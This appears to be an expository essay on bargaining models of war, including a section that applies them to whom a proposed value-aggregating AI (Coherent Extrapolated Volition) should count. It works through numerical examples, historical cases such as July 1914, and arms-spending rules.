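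Two things could change this conclusion. First, the dominant party may mind handing over resources more than losing them, perhaps because it would feel complicit in whatever the other side did with them. If it counts that complicity as a loss of more than 0.2, it will prefer war. Second, the harm may not depend on the size of the share. Suppose 0.2 of the prize is enough for the weaker party to do all the harm it wants, and this harm is worth −H to the dominant party. The harm is certain under the settlement but has only a 30% chance of happening after a war, so the dominant party prefers war if H is more than about 0.29. The parties would then have reason to bargain over how the weaker party may use its share as well as over its size.

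Britain may have refused on principle to accommodate Germany before the Second World War, but the statements Powell quotes from two British officials do not settle whether that was the reason. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought that this might be the first step in an expansion eastwards, but not necessarily. A few days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him." Britain could also expect each concession to make Germany stronger for its next demand, which is one of the commitment problems that Powell studies.

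War can also result from what each side expects the other to demand. In a bargaining game that Nash devised, and that Baliga and Sjöström discuss, both sides name the share they want at the same time, and incompatible demands lead to war. Suppose each side expects the other to demand everything. The weaker party can give in and get nothing, or demand something and get a war worth 0.2 to it, so it may as well demand everything too. The stronger party faces the same choice between nothing and a war worth 0.6. Neither can do better by changing its demand alone, so they fight, although demands of 0.3 and 0.7 would have been just as stable and would have kept the peace. If either side preferred nothing to war, it would give in, and this deadlock could not arise.

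### Prizes that seem impossible to divide

A dominant party that believes a prize cannot be divided can offer only everything or nothing. In the running example, giving up everything is worth 0 to it and war is worth 0.6, so it offers nothing, and the weaker party fights.

Fearon doubts that many prizes are indivisible, because states can use side payments or lotteries when they can't split the prize itself. In 1898, for example, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon accepts that leaders since the nineteenth century have found it harder to divide and trade land than seventeenth- and eighteenth-century rulers did, partly because of the rise of nationalism. Some of the later research that Powell cites supports the idea that people make a prize indivisible. Goddard argues that whether a prize seems indivisible depends on how each side justifies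 its claim during the bargaining, and Hassner argues that people come to see disputed land as indivisible the longer a dispute lasts. A government that offers nothing because the land is sacred to the nation may be unable to compromise because of its own earlier speeches.

Powell answers that the parties could draw lots instead. A draw with the same odds as a war would leave each of them 0.1 better off than fighting, and the weaker party would even accept a draw that gave it a 0.2 chance of winning. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both sides prefer arbitration to an expensive trial if each side's chances are about the same in either. Arbitration only helps if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

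In the running example, a weaker party that loses the draw gets nothing, while war is still worth 0.2 to it, so it will fight. A weaker party that would respect a lost draw would rather get nothing than fight, so it would have accepted an offer of nothing without a draw. A draw can therefore keep the peace only if something else restrains the loser, such as an outside power that would punish it or the prospect of more draws. The prospect of more draws may be why Mafia families could share out construction contracts by lot, since a family that ignored the result would presumably have lost its chance at the next contract. Two states that dispute a single holy city have no later draws to restrain the loser.

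### Exclusion among three parties

With only two parties, a dominant party can work out whether it is safe to offer the other nothing by comparing the other's chance of winning with its cost of fighting. That comparison may not be enough with three parties, because a party that could never win alone may still be a useful ally.

Suppose three parties are equally strong, any two are certain to defeat the third and take its share, and fighting costs each of them 0.1 of the prize. If each holds a third, two of them can take the other's 0.33 at a joint cost of 0.2. No other division prevents an attack either, because someone always holds at least a third, and the other two gain by attacking anyone who holds more than their joint cost of war. A division can be safe from every pair only if a pair's joint cost is at least a third of the prize.

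Suppose three parties are dividing a total of 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.2. An equal division is safe because two parties attacking the third would gain 0.33 at a combined cost of 0.4. But suppose two of the parties exclude the third and take half each. The excluded party cannot beat the two of them together, but either of them can invite it to join an attack on the other. That attack would gain 0.5 at a combined cost of 0.4. If the attacker that already holds half ends up with 0.75 and the excluded party with 0.25, each gains 0.05 after its costs, even though the war leaves the three parties worse off by at least 0.4 in total.

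In general, a division is safe only if no party gets more than a pair's joint cost of war, so every party must get something unless that cost is at least half the prize.

| Joint cost of war for a pair | Largest safe share | Smallest share in any safe division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | No division is safe | No division is safe |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the cost is between a third and a half of the prize, peaceful divisions exist, and all of them give each of the three parties a share.

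The example assumes that a pair is sure to win and that its members trust each other. If a pair wins only eight times in ten, an equal division is safe even when fighting costs each party 0.1, since a pair that already holds 0.67 would expect only 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from fighting. An excluded party that joins an attack must also trust its ally to hand over the promised share. If that share is 0.25 and fighting costs the party 0.2, it needs to be at least 80% confident. Baliga and Sjöström note that alliances can restrain an aggressor as well as help one, and here the two parties that hold half each could promise to defend each other. Whether that would be enough depends on whether each believes the other will turn down a better offer.

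Something similar can happen when one party is much stronger than the others. Suppose that two small groups each have a 0.08 chance of beating it alone, and that fighting reduces each group's payoff by 0.1. Each would accept a settlement that gives it nothing. But if they attack together and their chance rises to 0.25, because the stronger party has to defend itself in two places, the war is worth 0.05 to them jointly. The stronger party can safely give nothing to either group, but not to both. It could prevent the alliance by giving 0.05 to either of them.

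### Counting everyone so that nobody has a reason to fight

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) argued for including everybody, partly to avoid conflict. He proposed that if builders could make a superhumanly capable AI do anything, it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer to the people they wished to be, and should act where those wishes agree. He added a note to the essay saying that parts of it had become obsolete within two days, mainly the rules about how much agreement the AI should require.

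One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid giving living people a motive to fight over the AI's starting procedure. Suppose a man named Dennis thinks he should own the world. Other people would not want the builders to listen to him, and if they cannot put their own names in place of his, they need a general policy that they would be content for anybody to follow. Yudkowsky then imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are careful enough to worry that they might be mistaken. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice that would correct his errors whether or not he agreed with them. Counting everyone would do this, and Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should follow that advice themselves.

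His programmers accept the procedure partly because they expect that people who knew more would accept Islam. Their rivals may be just as confident of the opposite. Confidence about winning on the battlefield makes war more likely, because each side demands more than the other will give, but confidence about the result of a fair procedure makes each side value the settlement more. This effect lasts only until someone learns the result. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know whether projects careful enough to want to avoid such a conflict would still have anything to fight over.

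Counting everyone equally may also give the strongest actors less than they could get by fighting. A reader raises this objection in the discussion below Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanatory page on the proposal. If the purpose is to avoid conflict, the reader argues, the natural rule is to give each individual enough influence that they have no incentive to break away. An equal count greatly reduces the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who are best placed to disrupt the plan. On this view, a group whose war payoff is 0.2 needs at least 0.2, even if it contains only a thousandth of the world's people.

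The page's main defence of counting everyone equally is that people could settle on such a simple rule without first fighting over the weights. The reader replies that many other rules are also plausible, such as weighting people by their present influence or including everyone who has ever lived, and that none stands out enough to end the argument. The defence is strongest if a quarrel over weights would be disastrous, because even powerful actors would then face a high cost of fighting and might take less than they could hope to win.

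A party that is counted at the start can still end up with nothing. Yudkowsky accepts a real possibility that 80% of humanity would, even after reflection, vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to prohibit this in advance because he thinks programmers who wrote in their own list of rights would be taking the decision away from humanity. Suppose the minority has a war payoff of 0.1 and expects 0.2 if the majority respects its interests and 0 if it is disenfranchised. If it puts the chance of disenfranchisement at 40%, the procedure is worth 0.12 to it and it will accept. At 60%, the procedure is worth 0.08 and it will fight.

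Inclusion can even create a threat. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with seeing this problem in one procedure for combining people's wishes. Representatives of each view bargain, and if they fail to agree, a random draw makes one person dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Without an agreement, everyone else's expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to create hell. The procedure would give the 1% this power even if they had no chance of winning a war.

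### Those who cannot fight

The argument from conflict covers only parties that could make trouble. The Arbital page argues for leaving animals, the dead and any beings on distant planets out of the count, partly because they are not here to protest or withdraw political support. It adds that if animals matter, people who care about them can use their own influence on the animals' behalf.

Young children and tribes that have never heard of AI cannot protest either, but the page gives four reasons to count them. Ignoring powerless living people seems like something only a jerk would do, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence, and including them keeps the boundary simple. The first two reasons are moral, and only the third involves people who might fight.

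The same page considers a case in which 90% of humanity would happily enslave artificial people, and the AI's sponsors belong to the other 10%. It notes that the sponsors need not worry about losing the majority's support, because in this scenario the majority neither supported the project nor was in a position to permit it. It proposes leaving out the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's welfare, and argues that people who see nothing wrong with acting unilaterally have no grounds for complaint. This argument may answer a charge of unfairness, but it does not change the excluded people's chance of winning or cost of fighting, so it cannot show that exclusion is safe.

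*Moral Alignment*, a blog post that credits its central idea to Ronen Bar, objects to leaving the powerless dependent on other people's concern. It argues for AI that is explicitly a positive force for all sentient beings. An AI that faithfully followed human wishes might ignore the suffering of factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects, because many people don't seem to care much about it. These animals cannot refuse a settlement and have no chance of winning a fight, so if resisting has even the smallest cost, offering them nothing is enough to keep the peace.

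Animals could still affect the risk of war if people with power cared about them strongly enough. Suppose a group of activists would accept nothing for themselves but values the exclusion of animals at −s. They would fight under the same condition as a party facing persecution, when p + s exceeds c. According to the Arbital page, a small, determined minority would usually get its way without fighting, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once an advanced AI could supply their needs. But if nobody strong enough cares about shrimp, leaving them out carries no risk of war, and the case for including them has to be that their suffering matters.

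## How much should be offered when the other side's minimum is hidden?

So far, the dominant party has known its opponent's chance of winning and cost of fighting, so it could work out the smallest acceptable share and offer exactly that. Governments seldom know this much, because a rival knows better than anyone else how badly it wants the prize and how much hardship its people will bear. Theorists call such facts private information. When the other side's minimum is private, a lower offer leaves more for the side that makes it but carries a greater risk of war.

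Fearon analyses this gamble with his model in which one state changes the situation and the other must accept the change or go to war. The first state knows how likely each possible cost of war is for its opponent, but only the opponent knows the true cost. Taking everything except a share x amounts to a take-it-or-leave-it offer of x, so his results also apply to offers.

### A worked example

Suppose again that the weaker party would win a war with probability 0.3 and that fighting would cost the stronger party 0.1. Both sides know this. But the weaker party's cost is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, and only the weaker party knows it. Its smallest acceptable share is 0.3 minus that cost, so this share is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3.

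The weaker party accepts an offer of x if its minimum is no higher than x, which has a probability of x/0.3. The stronger party then keeps 1 − x. If the weaker party refuses, there is a war worth 0.6 to the stronger party. The stronger party's expected payoff is therefore

(x/0.3)(1 − x) + (1 − x/0.3)(0.6) = 0.6 + (x/0.3)(0.4 − x).

This is highest when x is 0.2. The table compares four offers, with the weaker party's payoff averaged over all its possible costs.

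| Offer | Risk of war | Stronger party's expected payoff | Weaker party's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Certain | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 2 in 3 | 0.70 | 0.167 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3 | 0.733 | 0.217 |
| 0.3 | None | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The stronger party stops at 0.2 because raising the offer to 0.21 would lose more than it gained. Two opponents in three would have accepted 0.2, so giving them an extra 0.01 lowers the stronger party's average payoff by about 0.0067. The higher offer wins over one more opponent in thirty, and the stronger party gets 0.79 from settling with that opponent instead of 0.6 from fighting, which raises its average payoff by only about 0.0063.

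Wars happen here without either side making a mistake. The stronger party has judged the odds correctly, and a weaker party whose minimum is 0.27 is right to refuse 0.2. Yet both would have been better off with any settlement between 0.27 and 0.4. Offering 0.3 would guarantee peace. Compared with the stronger party's best gamble, it would lower that party's expected payoff by only 0.033 and raise the weaker party's by 0.083. A third country could therefore prevent war by paying the stronger party slightly more than 0.033 to offer 0.3.

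In the appendix to his article, Fearon proves that there is a single best demand for a wide class of beliefs about the opponent's cost, those whose hazard rate never falls as the demand grows. The hazard rate measures how quickly the opponents who are still willing to accept drop out as the demand increases. Unless the best demand is at one end of the range, it is the one at which the hazard rate equals 1 divided by the stronger party's gain from peace over war. In the example, the opponents who accept 0.2 have costs between 0.1 and 0.3, so the hazard rate is 1/0.2, or 5. Peace leaves the stronger party 0.8 instead of 0.6, a gain of 0.2, so 1 divided by the gain is also 5.

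### When certain peace is worth buying

Fearon also proves that some risk of war always remains if the offering side's cost of fighting is small enough. In the example, the best offer is halfway between 0 and the stronger party's ceiling, which is 0.3 plus its own cost. If war costs it nothing, it offers 0.15 and there is an even chance of war. At a cost of 0.2, it offers 0.25 and the risk is one in six. Once its cost reaches 0.3, it offers the full 0.3 and there is no war. It has no reason to offer more, because even an opponent with no cost of fighting will accept 0.3.

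The best offer also depends on how uncertain the stronger party is. Suppose its cost is still 0.1, but it knows that the weaker party's cost is between 0.05 and 0.15. The weaker party's minimum is then between 0.15 and 0.25, and the best offer is 0.25, which is safe because every possible opponent accepts it. When all minimums in a range are equally likely, the safe offer is best if peace with the most demanding opponent would save the stronger party, compared with fighting, at least as much as the width of the range. Here it would save 0.15 and the width is 0.1. In the original example, it would save 0.1 and the width was 0.3.

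When uncertainty is great, the best offer can be nothing. If the weaker party's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, seven opponents in ten would rather accept nothing than fight. By offering nothing, the stronger party expects 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, and any positive offer gives it less. A dominant party may therefore offer a weaker one nothing, and end up at war three times in ten, even if it hasn't underestimated its opponent.

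All these figures depend on the stronger party being risk-neutral. If it valued each share at its square root and war were still worth 0.6 to it, it would offer 0.3 in the original example and avoid the gamble.

### Why the stronger party cannot simply ask

Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. In the worked example, the stronger party could likewise ask the weaker party what its minimum is. If the stronger party believed the answer, it would do best to offer that amount, so a weaker party that would settle for 0.05 would do better to claim that it needed 0.3. Every possible opponent would make the same claim, so the stronger party would learn nothing from it and would offer 0.2 as before.

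Fearon adds a stage to his model in which the threatened state can announce anything about its interests before the other state acts. Game theorists call such statements cheap talk, because making them does not directly change either side's payoffs. Fearon proves that if the other state does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as without the announcement. He suspects that this also holds when the demand can be random, but he could not prove it.

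Parties with a high minimum suffer most when minimums are hidden. A weaker party that truthfully says it would fight rather than accept 0.2 sounds the same as one that is bluffing. A party with a minimum of 0.05 benefits, because it gets 0.2 as long as the stronger party cannot tell the difference.

States also have reasons to understate their strength or their willingness to fight. Revealing a strength may help the enemy prepare for it or may spoil a surprise attack, and a government that admits it is willing to fight may look like the aggressor.

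Talk can matter more under other conditions. Fearon notes that a state may be able to build a reputation for honesty if it faces similar disputes often enough. In an ultimatum, the side making the offer tries to keep all the gains from avoiding war, but Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studies bargaining in which both sides share them. Larger demands can then persuade an adversary that a state would fight for a better outcome, provided that making a credible high demand does not guarantee a good result. Such signals can work without raising the risk of war, and they often reduce it. Fearon's result is therefore strongest where one side can dictate terms.

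### What makes a signal believable

According to Fearon, a signal is informative only if a less determined state might not want to send it. He lists five common ways for a state to make its statements costly:

- building weapons
- mobilising troops
- signing alliances
- supporting troops in a foreign country
- creating a domestic political penalty for backing down

An expensive signal does not always show that a party has a high minimum. Suppose the stronger party would offer 0.3 to a weaker party that spent 0.05 on a military parade, and 0.2 to one that did not. A weaker party with a minimum of 0.05 would hold the parade, because spending 0.05 would raise its offer by 0.1. One with a minimum of 0.3 would not, because it can already expect 0.3 from fighting and gains nothing by settling for the same amount. So only the party that was bluffing about its willingness to fight would hold the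 parade.

A weaker party with a high minimum is more willing to risk war for a better offer than one with a low minimum. Suppose that the weaker party can mobilise its army instead, that mobilising brings an even chance of war, and that the stronger party offers 0.3 if war does not follow. A party with a minimum of 0.05 would expect 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.175 from mobilising, so it would rather stay quiet and take 0.2. A party with a minimum of 0.15 would expect 0.225, so it would mobilise. Only parties with minimums above 0.1 would mobilise, so the stronger party can rule out lower minimums when it sees mobilisation.

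But the party with a minimum of 0.15 would have settled peacefully for 0.2 if mobilising had been impossible, and now it has an even chance of war. Some parties with higher minimums, who would certainly have fought, now get a settlement instead. On these figures the two effects cancel out, leaving the overall risk of war at one in three. Fearon points out that in other cases signalling can make war more likely than it would be without signals.

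Fighting can be a signal. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may fight a losing war against a large one to show that it is hard to subjugate. His examples are Finland against the Soviet Union and the Chechens against Russia. Similarly, a rising state may seek a war because it has no other convincing way to show how strong it has become.

### July 1914

Fearon uses the weeks before the First World War to show how reasons to bluff can make diplomacy fail. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect because the Germans knew that Russia had reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Jagow, had written that there was "certain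 to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

On 26 July the German ambassador in London began reporting that Britain might join a war on the side of France and Russia. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, told his assistant that France and England might promise to support Russia only to avoid alienating it, perhaps thinking that Germany's threat to mobilise was a bluff.

Bethmann also hid how strongly Germany supported Austria. If this became known, Germany would look like the aggressor, and he might lose the support of the Social Democrats at home and turn British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with a British proposal for a conference. As a result, the British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have realised until about 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning. By then, Austria and Germany would have found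 it much harder to back down.

Costly signals were dangerous in 1914 partly because leaders thought striking first would give them a large military advantage. Fearon argues that this shrank the range of settlements that either side could trust the other to keep, so a few mobilisations were enough to commit both sides to war. He also thinks German fear of growing Russian power made Berlin more willing to take the risk. The crisis therefore does not show what hidden information would have done by itself.

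### Disagreement about who would win

In the worked example, both sides knew the weaker party's chance of winning. If they disagree about the odds, there may be no settlement that both would accept. In the 100-dollar game, two players who each feel sure of winning will each demand at least $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both.

Fearon argues that fully rational players with the same information would agree about their relative strength, a principle he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. If their estimates differ, each must know something the other does not, and sharing it would reveal the settlement they are missing. As with a hidden cost of fighting, the question is then why the two sides don't share their information.

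Fearon's main example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japanese leaders rated their chances far higher than the Russians did, and most European observers agreed with the Russians. In 1903 Japan proposed a series of compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia made no real concessions. The Tsar and his advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would have diverted resources from Europe, but they believed Japan would not dare to attack.

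Japan had better information. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their own army. Britain, Japan's ally, was the only European power that understood this. That fits Fearon's explanation, because the outsider with better access to the facts made the better estimate.

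Japan could not use what it knew about the quality of its army to get a better settlement, because Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims. Japan could have made them more convincing by explaining how it planned to win, but this would have helped Russia counter the plan.

The political scientist Jonathan Kirshner objects that experts with the same facts do disagree. Fearon accepts this but calls it bounded rationality, meaning that analysts reason sensibly but cannot fully work out a problem as hard as war. Here the two differ mainly over how strictly to use the word "rational", but the practical difference is larger. If experts would still disagree after seeing all the facts, opening the archives and inviting inspectors would not be enough to reveal a settlement.

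Some of Fearon's evidence favours Kirshner's side. If hidden military strength often caused wars, leaders should sometimes lower their estimate of their chances of winning when an opponent refuses to back down. Fearon knew of no crisis in which this clearly happened, although leaders very often revise their opinion of an opponent's willingness to fight. He concludes that bounded rationality may be a more important cause of disagreements about strength than private information.

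### Can two optimists go to war?

Fey and Ramsay argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that optimism on both sides cannot cause a war between rational opponents if both know that war is wasteful, if war happens only when both prefer it to a negotiated settlement, and if it is evident to both on the eve of war that war is coming. Each side can then infer from the other's willingness to fight that the other has grounds for confidence. Each should therefore conclude that it has overestimated itself or underestimated its opponent, and they should settle.

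Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that optimism causes war by making a low offer look like a good gamble. To apply their model to the running example, suppose the weaker party's chance of winning is either 0.2 or 0.4, and only the weaker party knows which. Fighting costs each side 0.1, so the weaker party's minimum is either 0.1 or 0.3. The stronger party thinks there is a 40% chance that it faces the tougher opponent, whose minimum is 0.3.

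If the stronger party offers 0.3, it keeps 0.7 for certain. If it offers 0.1, it has a 60% chance of keeping 0.9 and a 40% chance of a war worth 0.5, for an average of 0.74. It therefore offers 0.1, and a tough opponent fights. If it had put the chance of a tough opponent above 50%, it would have offered 0.3 and avoided war. In this model, war happens exactly when the stronger party is optimistic enough to make the low offer and the weaker party is strong enough to refuse it.

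A bargaining range still exists here despite the stronger party's optimism. By its own estimate, that party would expect only 0.62 if war were certain, so it would rather concede 0.3 than fight. It risks war because it hopes the other side will accept 0.1.

Fey and Ramsay object that the optimism disappears before the fighting starts. Once the weaker party refuses 0.1, the stronger party knows it faces the tougher opponent and would like to offer 0.3, but the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar give two answers.

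With a third possible level of strength, the opponent's chance of winning could be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. The side making the offer may begin with 0.15, the lowest of the three minimums. If the opponent refuses, that side learns the opponent is not at the lowest level of strength, but it may still be optimistic enough to offer 0.4 and risk war again rather than offer the 0.65 that would guarantee peace.

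They also answer that unlimited last-minute offers would let one side impose peace. If a state that likes the status quo could always prevent war by making another proposal, it would never need to concede anything, because its opponent could not fight without its consent. They find the same flaw in Fey and Ramsay's model. In one of their examples, a negotiated settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2, while war is worth 0.25 to each. The side that gets 0.2 would rather fight, but the other can prevent this by choosing to negotiate.

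Slantchev and Tarar have the better argument about war between states. Fey and Ramsay's result suits contests that need the consent of both sides, such as a wager or an agreed duel, where an opponent's eagerness is a reason to withdraw. But a state that doubts its chances can avoid an invasion only by offering the invader enough. Its opponent's apparent eagerness also reveals less about the opponent's strength, since a weak state may threaten war to get a better settlement.

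When strength is private information, there may also be no bargaining procedure that guarantees peace. Liu shows that peace can be guaranteed only if the prize is large enough to give the strongest possible version of each side what it expects from war. This condition always holds when only the costs of war are hidden. Even if war might cost both sides nothing, the weaker would need at most 0.3 of the prize and the stronger at most 0.7, so dividing it that way would satisfy both.

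Hidden strength can make it impossible to guarantee peace. Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. Without secret weapons, the weaker party has a 0.3 chance of winning and the stronger party 0.7. Each has an even chance of holding a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning by 0.3, but the weapons cancel out if both have one. A party with the weapon doesn't know whether its opponent has one too, so it expects the weapon to add 0.15 to its chance of winning. The weaker party then expects to win with probability 0.45 and needs at least 0.35 to settle, while the stronger party expects to win with probability 0.85 and needs at least 0.75. Together they need 1.1, which is more than the prize is worth, so no mediator could design a procedure that always kept the peace.

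### Would longer bargaining help?

Fey and Kenkel explain why the stronger party cannot avoid the gamble by starting low and raising its offer after each refusal. If refusing 0.1 brought an offer of 0.3, a weaker party with a minimum of 0.05 would refuse 0.1 too. Every opponent that settles must therefore get the same terms, and any opponent whose minimum is higher must fight, just as with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

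In the worked example, the stronger party's best ultimatum gives it an expected payoff of 0.733. No exchange of proposals or threats could raise that payoff as long as the weaker party remained free to fight. The mobilisation scheme would have given the stronger party only 0.70.

Some procedures can still carry more risk of war than others. Suppose both sides name their demands at the same time and fight if the demands are incompatible. In the worked example, the stronger party could expect the weaker one to demand either 0.1 or everything, and two of the three possible opponents would then fight. If both sides instead expected a division at 0.3, there would be no war. Either expectation could sustain itself. Each outcome matches that of some ultimatum, though not necessarily the one the stronger party would have chosen.

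Bargaining over several rounds does not help either if delay reduces payoffs. In the models that Fey and Kenkel study, weaker opponents accept the initial offer and stronger ones fight at once. A house buyer, by contrast, may wait for the price to fall, because his private information is about how much he will enjoy the house if he gets it. Private information about war affects a party's payoff only if it fights, so a party that is going to fight has no reason to wait.

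The result covers private information on one side only, and the match with an ultimatum requires that neither chance events during the bargaining nor random choices by the parties affect the outcome. It also assumes that bargaining does not change what war is worth, which excludes surprise attacks and crises in which the threats themselves make a war more destructive.

Fey and Kenkel also examined records of international crises and found no statistically significant link between issuing an ultimatum and the outbreak of war. They expected this, since a state that bargains as well as it can should face the same risk of war under any of the best procedures. But the finding supports the model only weakly, because many other theories would also be consistent with it.

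### Predicting which crises become wars

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues from Fearon's model that states build everything they know about an opponent into their offers. War therefore comes from what they don't know, which researchers usually can't observe beforehand either. He compares a state to an archer who has allowed for the wind and the distance. Some arrows will still miss, but nobody can say in advance which ones.

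Gartzke concludes that researchers can identify the many pairs of states that have no reason or no means to fight, but will probably predict which crises become wars little better than chance. He thinks this is especially damaging for case studies. Even if a scholar correctly identifies the conditions that lead to war, some crises with the same conditions will end peacefully, so a few cases can neither refute nor establish the theory. Large samples that include crises without wars are more useful.

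Gartzke's claim that the odds of war are about even is too strong. It comes from a version of the 100-dollar game in which one state's cost of fighting is hidden and may be anything from zero up to a limit of at most $50. He has the other state demand the most that an opponent with average costs would accept, so half of its possible opponents fight. But this leaves out the $20 that war would cost the state making the demand. If the limit is $50, Gartzke's demand is $75, but the state would do better to demand $65, which only three in ten opponents would refuse. If the limit is $20 or less, it should demand $50, which no opponent would refuse. The odds are even only if fighting costs the state making the demand nothing.

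A researcher who predicted peace in all of these crises would therefore be right at least 70% of the time. The risk of war also depends on things outsiders can sometimes estimate, such as the losses the side making the demand would suffer in a war and how uncertain it is about its opponent. Gartzke expects fewer wars between states that can signal their intentions credibly by means that do less damage than war. It remains unpredictable whether, in a particular crisis, the opponent's minimum is above or below the offer.

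## Does paying parties their minimum encourage them to raise it?

The analysis so far has treated each party's chance of winning as fixed, but parties can improve it by buying arms before they bargain. A better chance of winning raises the smallest share they will accept, so a dominant party that always pays the minimum rewards preparation for war. The money spent on arms is lost even if nobody fights.

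### How much equal rivals spend on arms

*Bargaining Versus Fighting* (Skaperdas 2006) works through the standard model, in which two sides dispute a prize of size 1. Each side decides how much to spend on arms, and they cannot make binding agreements about how much to arm. They then fight or settle. Each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of their combined spending, so a side that spends 0.1 against an opponent's 0.3 has a one-in-four chance.

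Suppose that a settlement gives each side a share of the prize equal to its chance of winning a war, and that this chance equals its share of total arms spending. If neither side had any arms, either could claim the whole prize by buying a single rifle, so both arm. If each were spending 20% of the prize's value, one side could spend another 1% and raise its share from 50% to 51.22%, so it would keep arming. Both stop at 25%, where spending another 1% would raise a side's share only to 50.98%, slightly less than the extra spending. Each side then receives half the prize, after spending half that amount on weapons it doesn't use.

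If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a side with a chance p of winning has a war payoff of 0.8p, before subtracting its spending on arms. If the two sides split the savings from peace equally, each gets 0.8p + 0.1. A better chance of winning then adds less to a side's share, so each side spends a fifth of the prize on arms instead of a quarter.

Paying the other side only its minimum doesn't reduce this spending. If one side keeps all the savings and pays the other exactly 0.8p, both still spend 0.2, because their shares change just as much with strength as before. If each side's cost of fighting is instead a fixed amount, as in the running example, the minimum is p − 0.1. That rises one for one with the chance of winning, so each side spends the full 0.25.

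A fixed equal split removes the reason to arm for the negotiations. Skaperdas finds that each side then spends nothing on arms and keeps its half. But his formula for war implies that if one side has no arms, the other can buy a few, win for certain and take the 0.8 of the prize that survives the war, which is better than half. The equal split is therefore safe only if each side can be confident that the other isn't secretly arming.

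Skaperdas considers rules between these extremes, where a settlement can be any mixture of a fixed half and a share that follows strength. In this example, the weight on strength must be at least 0.6 to ensure that neither party ever has a reason to fight, however unequal their arms. At that minimum weight, a side's share is 0.6p + 0.2.

| Share of a side whose chance of winning is p | Each side's spending on arms | What each has left | Would a side that armed alone prefer war? |
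|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.8p + 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | No |
| 0.6p + 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

If the two sides expected to fight, each would spend 0.2 on arms and have 0.2 left on average. So two sides that divide the prize exactly according to strength arm more heavily than two sides preparing for war, because a peaceful division leaves the prize undamaged.

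Under the third rule, a party with no arms still gets 0.2, although it could win nothing by fighting. This lowers spending because a party that already has a decent share gains less by becoming strong. The objection is therefore right about a rule that gives each party exactly its minimum, but weaker against one that guarantees the minimum and gives more to weak parties.

In the model, the two sides are identical and bargain only once. A small group facing a large state may be unable to become much stronger however much it spends, and in that case giving it its minimum would do little to encourage it to arm.

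### Which rules for dividing a prize cause the least arming?

Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, ask the same question about two equal countries that can trade with each other if they settle, but not if they fight. They compare three rules from bargaining theory:

- **Split the surplus** gives both countries the same gain over their war payoffs.
- **Nash bargaining** chooses the division that makes the product of those two gains as large as possible.
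- **Equal sacrifice** starts from the best result that each country could hope for in a settlement and makes both fall short of it by the same amount.

When the gains from trade are modest, countries arm most under the split-the-surplus rule, less under Nash bargaining and least under equal sacrifice. Suppose that trade would raise the output of two countries with equal shares by about two fifths. According to Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formulas, each country would spend half of its resources on arms if it expected war, about 41% under split the surplus, 37% under Nash bargaining and 31% under equal sacrifice. They describe a rule that gives war payoffs less influence as a stronger norm against threats.

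Larger gains from trade can remove the reason to arm. If trade at least doubles the countries' output, neither wants the whole resource, because it would then have nobody to trade with. The best result each can hope for no longer depends on its military strength, and under the equal sacrifice rule neither arms. Under the split the surplus rule, an unarmed peace is also possible when trade multiplies output by between two and four, though the countries may still end up armed. Under Nash bargaining, they always keep some weapons.

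It is not obvious why a strong country would accept a rule that ignores much of its strength when no authority can enforce it. Skaperdas answers that military power rarely singles out one settlement. Many divisions are better than war for both sides, so custom can help choose among them, and a custom that gives less weight to arms leaves both sides richer. This answer applies only to divisions within that bargaining range.

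### When the same dispute returns every year

A government that gives a rival its minimum this year may face a stronger rival next year. Skaperdas extends his model to a dispute that the two sides must settle again in every period. A war would give the winner the prize for good, but would permanently reduce it by a fifth.

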